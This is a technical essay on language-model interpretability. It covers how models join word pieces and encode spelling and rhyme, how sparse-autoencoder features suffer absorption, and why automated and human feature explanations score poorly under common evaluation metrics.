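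One experiment measured attention in 5,571 two-token words to find out how the pieces are joined. In the first two or three layers, the second piece attends strongly to the first, more than a single-token word attends to what precedes it. This attention then falls by up to about 90%. The feed-forward layers start to supply a representation of the whole word around layers 3 and 4, a few layers before that representation dominates the hidden state.

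The best evidence that the model needs this second step comes from removing it. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", identified the feed-forward updates at "ing" that matched the whole word, and deleted them. The deletions affected only about 5% of layers, but the researchers could then read back the word only 18% of the time, down from 85%. Deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

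They also tested whether the damage extends to the model's recall of facts about a word. Llama-2-7b named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was whole and 88% when it was artificially split. Random deletions reduced the 88% to 74%, while deleting the updates for the country's name reduced it to 41%. Since random deletions also lowered accuracy, part of the loss probably comes from disrupting factual recall in general. The much larger drop from the targeted deletions still suggests that the model uses the joined word when it looks up the capital.

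Kaplan and colleagues found further evidence that a word's joined representation is not just a sum of its pieces' embeddings. They turned the joined representations into new vocabulary entries and briefly trained only those entries. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before the change. When they instead created the new entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces, accuracy was 47.3%.

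### How attention finds the right piece

Both of those studies ran the model on selected text. Kamoda and colleagues instead calculated from the weights of GPT-2 small which earlier tokens its first attention layer favours. The layer has 12 attention heads, each of which scores all earlier tokens and takes more information from those with higher scores. The input for each token is the sum of a token embedding **e** and a position embedding **p**, so the researchers could split every score into six terms. The most important term for joining words depends on both tokens:

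$$T^{ee}_{i,j,h} = \frac{\mathbf{e}_i\, W_h\, \mathbf{e}_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

In this formula, i is the current token, j is an earlier one, and W_h is a matrix for head h. The two σ values come from the model's normalisation step.

For a current token "iens", the researchers computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, " sap" scored highest and "Al" second highest; with "iens", they form " sapiens" and "Aliens". The token " al", as in " aliens", came fifth. The same head links " Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it helps join names as well as words.

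Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores separate common token pairs in web text from rare ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 did best with an average of 0.88, while head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly favours earlier copies of the current token. Two other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. In head 7, a token therefore attends most to tokens that are close and often precede it. On real text, head 7 showed the predicted preference for nearby tokens.

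This analysis explains only part of detokenisation. It covers one layer of an old model, GPT-2, and newer models encode position differently. A single-token word doesn't need its neighbour to complete it, so the model should attend less to nearby tokens when it processes one. Kamoda and colleagues don't explain how GPT-2 does this.

The piece "iens" occurs in words about early humans and about extraterrestrials, so a label based on either subject would be misleading. It still makes sense for the attention head to treat "iens" the same way in both words, because the head uses the piece's identity to find the other half of the word. A feature that fires on "iens" everywhere could serve the same purpose, even though its examples share no meaning.

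### What models know about spelling

Detokenisation requires a model to distinguish word pieces, but not to represent how they are spelled. Models do encode a good deal of information about spelling, although they receive each token as a number rather than a string of letters.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. Half the tokens contained the letter, so chance accuracy was 50%. Longer tokens contain more letters, so the researchers matched the two halves for length. Accuracy was 75.5% for GPT-2 and 84.0% for GPT-J, a larger open model.

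To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text. In one experiment, the tokeniser cut every word into three-letter chunks, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The classifier reached 50.1% on chunks at the start of a word and 80.3% on later chunks. Sato and Sasano attribute the difference to English spelling, which limits what can follow a given chunk. For example, "tch" usually comes after a short vowel. A model that learns which pieces can follow each other therefore also learns something about their letters.

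Ordinary tokenisation is another source of information. When the researchers replaced every letter in the training text at random, a model with byte-pair encoding still reached 58.2%, while a model that read whole words stayed at 50.0%. The text contained no words to learn from, so the information had to come from the tokeniser. Its merge rules make some letter pairs more likely to stay together and others more likely to be split. The base64 feature for digits reflected a similar effect.

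Meaning contributes too. The small model's accuracy was 66.7% with ordinary text and 53.8% when Sato and Sasano consistently replaced each vocabulary entry with its own random string. This replacement preserves grammar but breaks the link between form and meaning. In a separate test with whole-word tokens, removing grammatical endings such as "-s" and "-ed" reduced accuracy from 61.2% to 58.2%. Spelling and meaning are therefore partly linked in the embeddings, which makes it harder to classify a feature as purely one or the other. These experiments covered only English and small models.

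Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.41% correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86% correctly. For the three models with larger vocabularies, classifiers could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but did worse on each later letter. In later layers, the classifiers could identify each letter almost perfectly just before the model wrote it. For Llama-3-8B, the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply just before the middle of the network.

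Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) seem at first to disagree. In *Character Information in Language Models*, they found that most of the spelling information is already in the embedding. They tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a sentence with no question about spelling, linear probes on a word's own tokens predicted its first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than features such as word length did. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the embeddings.

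The two results are mostly compatible. The 70% is a share of the spelling information the probes could read at the word, not of the full spelling, so the embeddings can hold most of that information without holding enough to spell "language". Acharya and colleagues also found that asking about spelling adds a second signal at the point where the model is about to answer. This signal appears in the later layers and grows with model size, much as Hiraoka and Inui would predict.

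In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was harder to read at the answer than at the word, while in the much larger Phi-4 it was easier. Acharya and colleagues don't claim to know whether the large model computes something new there or only rearranges information it already has. Their probes also don't show that the model uses this information.

Still, representing how a piece ends can help a model predict the next one. If feature 20251 in GPT-2 small does detect word pieces that end in "u", it narrows down the next piece without identifying the word. It would do this in both "Support" and "useless", whatever the words mean.

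### Rhyme

Rhyme groups words by their endings, regardless of meaning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder of 30 million features, traced how the features influence each other, and checked the result by changing activations in the original model.

In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, features for rhymes with "it" and similar endings were active. These fed into features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", which influenced both the last word and the way the line led up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". Changing the rhyme features directly also affected the last word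 as predicted.

In another test with 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a chosen word at the line break, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The same change at other tokens had no effect.

The rhyme features have a clear role, because the next step in the computation needs a word with a particular ending, even though someone who read only the rhyming words would find nothing in common between a rabbit, a habit and grabbing something. The features may follow sound more than spelling, but the couplet alone isn't enough to tell. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers selected their cases and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *What's the Plan?* extends the result beyond Claude, using simpler methods. It reports that in many models, steering can change the rhyme the model produces, such as one in "-ight".

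### From word pieces to individual features

These experiments make it likely that some fragment features are intermediate steps. A feature may identify a piece so that attention can find the rest of the word, narrow down the next piece, or select words that rhyme. In each case, a researcher would learn more from what the feature influences than from a list of the words in which it fires. For example, the model needs the piece "rolling" to build "patrolling", but the meaning of rolling is irrelevant to the result.

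However, the evidence for detokenisation mostly concerns parts of the model larger than individual features. Feucht and colleagues read whole hidden states, Kaplan and colleagues deleted whole feed-forward updates, and Kamoda and colleagues analysed whole attention heads. Their results explain why a model has to represent "iens" or "rolling", but not why one feature should fire on hundreds of different tokens that end in "u", since the model could use a separate direction for each token. The spelling and rhyme studies offer better reasons for such groupings, but the spelling studies didn't test individual dictionary features.

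The example closest to a complete trace also comes from the Anthropic study. In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", the researchers saw the pieces of "contraire" combine and activate features for opposites that Claude also uses in other languages. This example covers only one word in one prompt, and the features belong to a replacement model that only approximates Claude.

A fairly simple experiment is still missing for features such as 20251. Researchers could switch the feature off and measure whether GPT-2 becomes worse at predicting what follows a piece that ends in "u", compared with pieces that end in other letters. If the predictions didn't change, the feature might reflect a real difference between tokens without the model ever using that difference, or other features might have the same effect on the predictions.

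## Experiments on the dictionary: how sparse autoencoders handle spelling

A feature is a unit of the dictionary, not of the model, so if it responds to an odd set of fragments, that may partly be a result of how researchers trained the dictionary. Spelling is a convenient way to test this because anyone can check whether a token starts with "S", while for most features nobody knows the correct rule in advance.

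Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for first-letter features for each of the 26 letters. They found features that seemed to detect a first letter but did not activate on some words that begin with it, for no reason visible in the words themselves.

### Finding a "starts with S" feature

The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that paired several words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with "T", and ended with a new single-token word whose first letter the model had to name. They recorded the hidden state at that word's token and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. Each probe provides a direction that represents its letter, found without a dictionary.

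They then searched Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 features for the feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). For each letter, only one or two features stood out. Choosing the single feature that best predicted the letter instead gave nearly the same results.

No dictionary matched the probes. The type of error depended on L0, the average number of features active on a token. With a low L0, the letter features missed many words but rarely fired on the wrong letter, and with a high L0 the reverse was true.

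Some letters had two features. In a dictionary for layer 0, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever adding another feature to a classifier raised its F1 score by more than 0.03, and the second "L" feature raised it by about 0.08. A split like this hardly makes the features harder to explain, because each one still follows a rule short enough to fit in a label.

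### The missing word "short"

Feature 6510, in a 16,000-feature dictionary for layer 3, looks like a detector for tokens that start with "S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, feature 1085 fires, which responds to variants of this word, including "short" and "SHORT".

Feature 1085 has an output direction with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "S" probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But on " short" it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction to the hidden state.

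To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers switched off one feature at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the "S" direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model therefore relied on the "S" component of a feature that anyone reading its examples would label "the word short".

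Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption: a general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature has taken over its role.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for everything else specific to "short". The hidden state at " short" contains **s** + **w**. Without absorption, the dictionary needs two active features to rebuild this sum, but an absorbing "short" feature has the direction **s** + **w** and rebuilds it alone.

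| Token | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| " short" | "starts with S" and "short": 2 | "short": 1 |
| A word in "S" without a feature of its own | "starts with S": 1 | "starts with S": 1 |
| A word that starts with another letter | neither: 0 | neither: 0 |

Suppose 1,000 tokens in a text start with "S" and 20 of them are " short". The two features fire 1,020 times in total without absorption and 1,000 times with it, and the reconstruction is equally good in both cases. Gemma Scope's training objective adds a penalty of λ for every active feature, so absorption lowers the total penalty by 20λ.

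The paper also proves this for intermediate cases. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On " short", the "S" feature has strength 1 − δ, the "short" feature has strength 1 and direction **w** + δ**s**, and the sum is correct for every δ:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s} + (\mathbf{w} + \delta\,\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$$

If p₁₁ is the probability of " short" and p₁₀ that of any other word in "S", the expected total strength of the two features is

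$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Total strength falls steadily as δ rises, so penalizing it pushes training towards full absorption. A penalty on the number of active features stays the same until the "S" feature is completely off, when the count drops from two to one.

The proof assumes that the two directions are perpendicular and that both are always present at full strength. To test the idea, the researchers trained small dictionaries on artificial data with four known features. When the four fired independently, the dictionaries recovered all of them. When one fired only when another did, the dictionaries learned an absorbed pair. Because the researchers had designed the data, the gap in the general feature must have come from the dictionaries.

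Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, the dictionary's version of it still fired alongside the specific one, but with a strength of 0.22 instead of 1. Once the general feature's true strength fell to 0.75, the dictionary's version stopped firing. A feature may therefore seem to respond weakly to some words without its examples showing why.

The opposite can happen too, with one general feature replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, and they calculate when it pays. Suppose k related features are active at once, each consisting of a shared direction and its own deviation of size α. Coding them separately costs kλ. A single shared feature costs λ plus the squared error of the missing deviations, which is kα² if they are perpendicular. The shared feature is cheaper when

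$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

On synthetic data, this boundary was accurate to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. It doesn't apply to features for tokens that end in "u", because the formula requires at least two specific features to be active together, and each position in a text holds only one token. These tokens are more likely grouped because the dictionary is small. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,000 features is too small to have one for each token.

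### How often it happens, and what newer designs change

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of a letter's features activated. They counted a token as absorption if one other feature had a direction at least slightly aligned with the probe's and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

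"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including ones trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in sparser dictionaries and in those with more features. The paper's measure probably underestimates the rate, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. The measure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, since attention has by then moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

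Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, report exact rates for 36 dictionaries on the first-letter task with Gemma. Their test required another feature to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction, and did not involve switching features off. In 65,000-feature dictionaries that keep only the K strongest features, the average rate was 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. No dictionary of this design exceeded 2.4% at an L0 of 160 or more. In dictionaries with a penalty on total strength, the rate was at most 7.8%, but the sparsest of these barely had letter features.

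Raising L0 has drawbacks. The table shows three keep-K dictionaries, each with 65,000 features. A feature counts as "specific" here if at least half of the tokens it fires on start with the letter.

| L0 | Letter's tokens on which only a specific feature fires | Chance that a letter feature fires when a specific one does | Letters for which the main letter feature fires on at least half of the tokens |
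|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, the gaps are gone, but a typical "S" feature would also fire on most words that begin with seven or eight other letters, so an observer would call it polysemantic. The model and the task are the same in all three rows, so the dictionary's sparsity determines whether a letter feature looks incomplete, clean or mixed.

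Changing the design helps more. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs and found that Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption in the usual range of L0. A Matryoshka dictionary is a set of nested dictionaries of increasing size, trained together, so the first features have to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones. A small dictionary may have no feature for "short", so a general feature such as "starts with S" is useful there. Absorption increased with the number of features in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. They reconstruct activations less accurately than the best designs do at the same L0.

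Later proposals use the same task. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of general and specific features into the dictionary, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of related concepts. Absorption can affect any general feature that has more specific cases, including semantic features.

### What absorption does to a label

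An accurate label for feature 6510 would be "tokens that start with S, except 'short' and an arbitrary list of other words". The exceptions depend on which words have their own features in the dictionary and need not have anything in common, so no short phrase can describe them. At an absorption rate of 22–32%, the list would contain roughly a quarter of the tokens that start with a given letter.

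The automated pipeline is unlikely to detect the problem, because the explainer's examples never show " short" as an active token and random counterexamples rarely contain it without another word starting with "S". In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, scores for automated explanations generally rose with the number of features, while absorption became worse. Choosing among these dictionaries by explanation score would therefore favor the ones with more hidden exceptions.

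The label for the specific feature, "the word short", is also incomplete because it describes where feature 1085 fires but not that the feature signals to later layers that the word starts with "S".

Even without absorption, the letter rule is only approximate. For each letter and dictionary, Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the most selective feature that covered most of the letter's tokens. The feature's tokens closely matched the letter's in only 5% of cases. In 55%, the feature covered almost all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place or at the start of a later part, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for "b". The features seem to represent the presence of a letter near the start of a token, a concept with no ordinary English term.

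Absorption could also explain the low density of feature 20251 in GPT-2 small. The feature might follow the simpler rule "ends in u", rather than firing only in the middle of a word, with common words such as "you" absorbed by features of their own. The next tokens it promotes still favour the mid-word reading. One way to test this would be to check whether the features that fire on "you" contain feature 20251's direction.

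### Dictionaries that encode whole passages

Absorption explains why a spelling feature has gaps, but not why dictionaries contain so many spelling features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the large number to the training task. A standard dictionary must reconstruct the activations at each token separately, so training rewards it for recording the exact word and its formatting as well as its meaning. All this information must share a small number of active features.

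The experiments used dictionaries trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, averaged 128 active features per input, and was trained on the same billion tokens of text. The standard version, BatchTopK, encoded one token at a time. Mean-Chunk averaged the activations over a span of 32 to 512 tokens and encoded the average. Cross-Chunk used one span to predict the average of a neighbouring span from the same document.

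Averaging over a span of 128 tokens reduces a signal that appears on only one token to 1/128 of its strength, while the signal from a topic that affects every token remains strong.

To compare the results, the researchers drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and showed a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten texts that strongly activated each feature. The texts came from ten different documents, and the judge didn't know which dictionary a feature belonged to. A feature passed if:

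- one coherent meaning or function was the best explanation for at least six of the ten texts, and
- no rule based on form alone, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was sufficient to explain the pattern.

17.2% of features passed in the token-level dictionary, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. With samples of this size, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Temporal, a token-level design that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features, did no better than the standard version, at 16.8%.

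The other 82.8% of token-level features are not necessarily lexical. The judge could fail a feature because a surface rule explained at least eight of the ten texts, or because it found no reusable rule that covered at least six, and the pass rate doesn't separate these two outcomes. A fragment feature could fail for either reason, depending on whether the judge identified the spelling. The result also depends on one language model's judgement, and nearly two-thirds of Mean-Chunk's features failed too.

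In the second experiment, the researchers chose one feature per dictionary for each of five kinds of reasoning and set a threshold that the feature exceeded on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. They then tested each feature on 100 new passages written by a language model and on two rewrites of each passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the usual cue words and another that kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

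The clearest result was for backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan after an obstacle. "Wait" is a typical cue, but it also appears in text without backtracking, such as a request to wait by an entrance. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages when they had no cue words. Both token-level designs detected less than 5%, which is about the detection rate that the threshold allowed on ordinary text.

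This test was harder for the token-level designs because the rewrites without cues removed the words their features had fired on, while the rewrites without reasoning deliberately kept them. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by saying they want to find reasoning that lacks such words.

The scoring method also accounted for some of the apparent reliance on cues. A token-level feature's score for a document was its strongest activation on any single token. When the researchers instead averaged its activations over 128-token spans and reset the threshold, BatchTopK detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but correctly rejected 24 points more of the passages that had only the cue words.

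### What comes from the model and what from the dictionary

Given these experiments, an odd fragment feature may be the dictionary's distortion of a simpler feature of the model, or it may accurately capture activations that contain a lot of information about the form of words.

The first reading is well supported for gaps such as the one at " short", because the probe finds the letter, the model uses it, and the artificial data reproduce the failure. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also examined the encoder's scores in keep-K dictionaries on tokens where a specific feature fired but the letter feature did not. With K at 20, the letter feature's score was still positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. The encoder had detected the letter, but other features scored higher and took the 20 places.

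Other gaps seem to come from the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the tokens missing from the most selective letter features were mostly non-English. The feature for "b", for example, missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". No other feature had absorbed these tokens. The probes often failed on them too, which suggests that the model represents their first letters only weakly and that the letter features are accurate in leaving them out.

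The chunk experiment fits the second reading better than it may seem to. The same layer of the same model can yield about twice as many semantic features when researchers change what the dictionary encodes. But averaging removes much of the information about individual tokens before the dictionary receives it, so the standard dictionary may simply be describing information that is missing from Mean-Chunk's input. The experiments with spelling probes also fit this reading, since researchers found letters in the model's embeddings without using a dictionary.

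Most likely, the model supplies the spelling information and the dictionary largely determines how it is divided among features. A theorem about sparsity penalties suggests that they also favour stable word cues over meanings that can be worded in many ways, which would further increase the share of lexical features. But dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also contain features that look interpretable, so a feature that fits a tidy spelling rule doesn't by itself prove that the model uses that rule.

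Chanin and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses these features to spell by switching off the feature for a word's true first letter and switching on the feature for another letter. With the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, this often made Gemma name the new letter, but the edit completely changed the answer for some tokens and had no effect on others.

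## Tests of explanations: why a short English description fails

Absorption can leave a feature with exceptions that no short phrase covers, but some fragment features follow simple rules and still get bad labels. Feature 36 could be described in four words as "tokens ending in u", but the explainer described it as detecting "short substrings". The cause of a bad label depends on whether a short, true description exists and whether the explainer had the evidence to find it.

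### No rule, a missed rule or a rule about the output

A feature's fragments may have nothing in common, and neuron 1380 in GPT-2 small may be an example. If no rule connects the fragments, the only true description is a list, so a short English description is inadequate. But it is hard to prove that no rule exists, because it may be hidden, as it was for one of the base64 features that Bricken and colleagues studied.

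In other cases, the fragments share a spelling rule that can be stated briefly in English, but the explainer misses it, as happened with feature 36. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this failure to current models' difficulty in recognising character patterns from a handful of examples. Rules about how tokens end may also be harder to notice than rules about how they begin, since Hiraoka and Inui found that the embeddings of several models encode a token's first letter better than its later ones. Explainers sometimes do notice the letter, as the labels for feature 20251 in GPT-2 small showed.

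The rule may also concern what the model will output next. The tokens that feature 8637 in Gemma-2-2B promotes most all begin with "e", so "predicts a token that starts with e" would be a short and useful label. An explainer that receives only the passages on which the feature fires can't infer this rule from the active tokens.

### An audit of 50 explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined how often automated explanations fail, and in what way, as part of the fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentored research programme in AI alignment. They took the first 50 of about 16,000 features in a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They generated the explanations with Delphi, the library for EleutherAI's pipeline, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. For comparison, they obtained a human description of each feature.

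An explanation had to meet five criteria: account for most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, take edge cases and weaker activations into account, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 explanations, 19 (38%) failed at least one criterion.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
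| About the input, although the feature mainly predicts output | 7 | Feature 11: anticipates a next token related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges in event announcements |

The other factual error was about feature 6. The explainer attributed its activations to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. The explainer probably picked the wrong word from the phrase "on television".

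The 38% figure is rough. It comes from 50 features, so the true rate for this dictionary could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The same two people also set the criteria and applied them. Under those criteria, an explanation must be short as well as accurate, so a complete list of unrelated fragments would fail even if no shorter description were true.

For this reason, the audit can't show how often fragments share no rule. It has no category for such features, and any it included would probably have counted as too broad, too narrow or too long. It does contain a clear case in which the explainer missed a spelling rule (feature 36) and seven in which it missed a rule about the output.

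### Why human experts scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne then tried to produce better explanations. They built an agent, a language model with tools for sampling weaker activations, writing test sentences, changing a feature's strength while the model generates text, and scoring its own drafts. They also asked human interpretability experts to describe features using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. All three methods covered 27 features.

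| Source of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

The experts did far worse on detection and fuzzing, although they had written their descriptions to meet the five criteria. Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the dictionary itself limits how well its features can be explained. If features are split, absorbed or polysemantic, many have no clean one-sentence description, so a better explainer could not find one either.

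Their results by token concentration, the share of a feature's activations that fall on its most common token, fit this view. The scores here average the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The best available descriptions averaged 91.6% for the five narrow features (concentration of at least 0.5), 89.3% for features between 0.2 and 0.5, 79.0% for those between 0.1 and 0.2, and 76.7% for the five diffuse features (below 0.1). A feature that fires on many different tokens ending in "u" would probably belong in one of the lower-concentration groups, even though its rule is simple.

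Equally broad descriptions also scored very differently on different features. "Month names in temporal contexts" reached 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" reached 39% and 68%. The first feature seems to have a clean pattern that the second lacks.

However, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe another explanation, that the scorer penalises accurate qualifications. More than 98% of a feature's activations lie below the strongest ones, and these weaker activations are much noisier. An expert who accounts for them has to add conditions and exceptions, which make the description harder for the scorer to apply.

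Delphi's description of feature 1, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which added "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. Both descriptions covered "so far", so either the additions were wrong or the scorer misapplied them, perhaps by accepting any passage that contains "so" or "to". The human description of feature 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, was accurate in manual tests but scored 30.5% and 26.5%, which is below chance. An uninformative description should score close to chance, so this one apparently led the scorer to wrong answers.

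A ceiling in the dictionary would explain why careful descriptions don't beat automated ones, but not why they score 27 percentage points lower on detection. The embedding score also suggests that something else contributes to this gap. It compares vectors computed from the description and the passages, without asking a language model to apply the description as a rule, and the experts' descriptions scored nearly the same as those from the other methods. This evidence is only suggestive, because a score that hardly separates the three methods may be insensitive to quality.

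The automated methods also had an advantage unrelated to accuracy. The agent could see its scores while it worked, and on feature 7 it reworded its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result outperformed both Delphi and the agent.

Both readings could be true. A dictionary may produce features with messy weak activations, and describing these may require qualifications that the scorer can't handle. The results by token concentration can't distinguish the two readings, since diffuse features may both lack a clean rule and need longer descriptions. Spelling rules allow a more direct test, because a program can apply "ends in u" to every token exactly. If the program predicted the feature well and the language model scorer didn't, the problem would be the scorer.

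### Descriptions of what a feature predicts

Parkhamchuk and Payne found that about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by their effect on the output. They report that every automated method they tried gave wrong explanations for these features. For feature 11, a human expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input patterns scored 85.5%.

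In detection, a description of the output helps the scorer indirectly at best, because the scorer must work out where a model would expect such a token, and that token may not appear in the passage. The agent had a steering tool that could have revealed such effects but rarely used it, because the results didn't improve its scores.

The missing evidence, the tokens that each feature promotes, is easy to obtain. EleutherAI computed these tokens in an early version of its pipeline and considered them useful for sharpening explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne point out that Delphi doesn't examine them. For fragment features, these tokens can be the best clue, as they were for feature 20251.

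People can also easily put such rules into a few words. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed labels that human experts wrote for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. "Promotes singular verbs" appears on 25 features, and "predicts plural verbs" on 14. An explainer could write the same kind of label for a feature that predicts a certain letter if the explainer received the promoted tokens and the score rewarded using them.

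### How a vague description gets a good score

"Short substrings" is a partly accurate description of feature 36, since tokens that end in "u" are often short pieces of words, but it also fits a great many tokens on which the feature is inactive. Recall and precision measure these two aspects separately. Recall is the share of the feature's active tokens that the description matches, and precision is the share of matching tokens on which the feature is active.

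The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a feature fires on 2,000 tokens in a text of 1,000,000. The description "short word pieces" matches 200,000 tokens, including 1,900 of the 2,000 on which the feature fires. "Tokens ending in u" matches 2,100 tokens, including the same 1,900.

| Invented example | "Short word pieces" | "Tokens ending in u" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens | 200,000 | 2,100 |
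| Matching tokens that are active | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88% | 97% |
| Precision | 0.95% | 90% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive tokens that the description excludes. "Short word pieces" excludes 799,900 of the 998,000 inactive tokens, or about 80%, so its balanced accuracy is (95 + 80) / 2, or roughly 88%. The score is this high even though more than 99% of the tokens that match the description are inactive.

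A test with random negatives hides the problem because active tokens are far more common in the test than in real text. Suppose the test has 50 active tokens and 20 random inactive ones. "Short word pieces" would match about 47 of the active tokens and four of the inactive ones, so its precision on the test would be about 92%. "Tokens ending in u" would match the same number of active tokens and almost certainly none of the inactive ones. The two descriptions would differ by only about four answers out of 70, which could easily come from a scorer's ordinary mistakes.

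The example applies to fuzzing, which tests single tokens. The same description would score worse on detection, because almost every 32-token passage contains a short word piece. A scorer that applied the description literally would accept nearly all passages, and its balanced accuracy would fall to about 50%. But random passages rarely reveal that some other descriptions are too broad, such as "stop" for a feature that needs "don't stop".

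Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well 18 measures detect descriptions that are too broad. They started with the correct concept for a unit, added false matches at random until the concept covered twice as many inputs, and checked whether each measure's score fell by more than 0.001. In experiments on vision and language models, recall never fell by that much. Balanced accuracy did for 54% of units, and the F1 score did for more than 99%.

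The arithmetic shows why rare features are the hard case. Let p be the share of tokens on which a feature fires, and suppose that a perfect description gains as many false matches as it has true ones. Balanced accuracy then falls by

$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

For a feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens, this is about a tenth of a percentage point. The F1 score falls from 1 to 2/3 however rare the feature is, because precision drops to one half. Most word-piece features described on Neuronpedia fire on far fewer than 1% of tokens.

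Correlation between predicted and true activations also passed the test when Oikarinen and colleagues used random inputs. It failed when half of the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly and the rest were random, which is how researchers usually compute the simulation score. Precision alone is not enough, since it often failed to detect that a description covered only half of the right cases. A measure has to penalize both missed cases and wrongly included ones, as F1 does.

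### Earlier and later checks of precision

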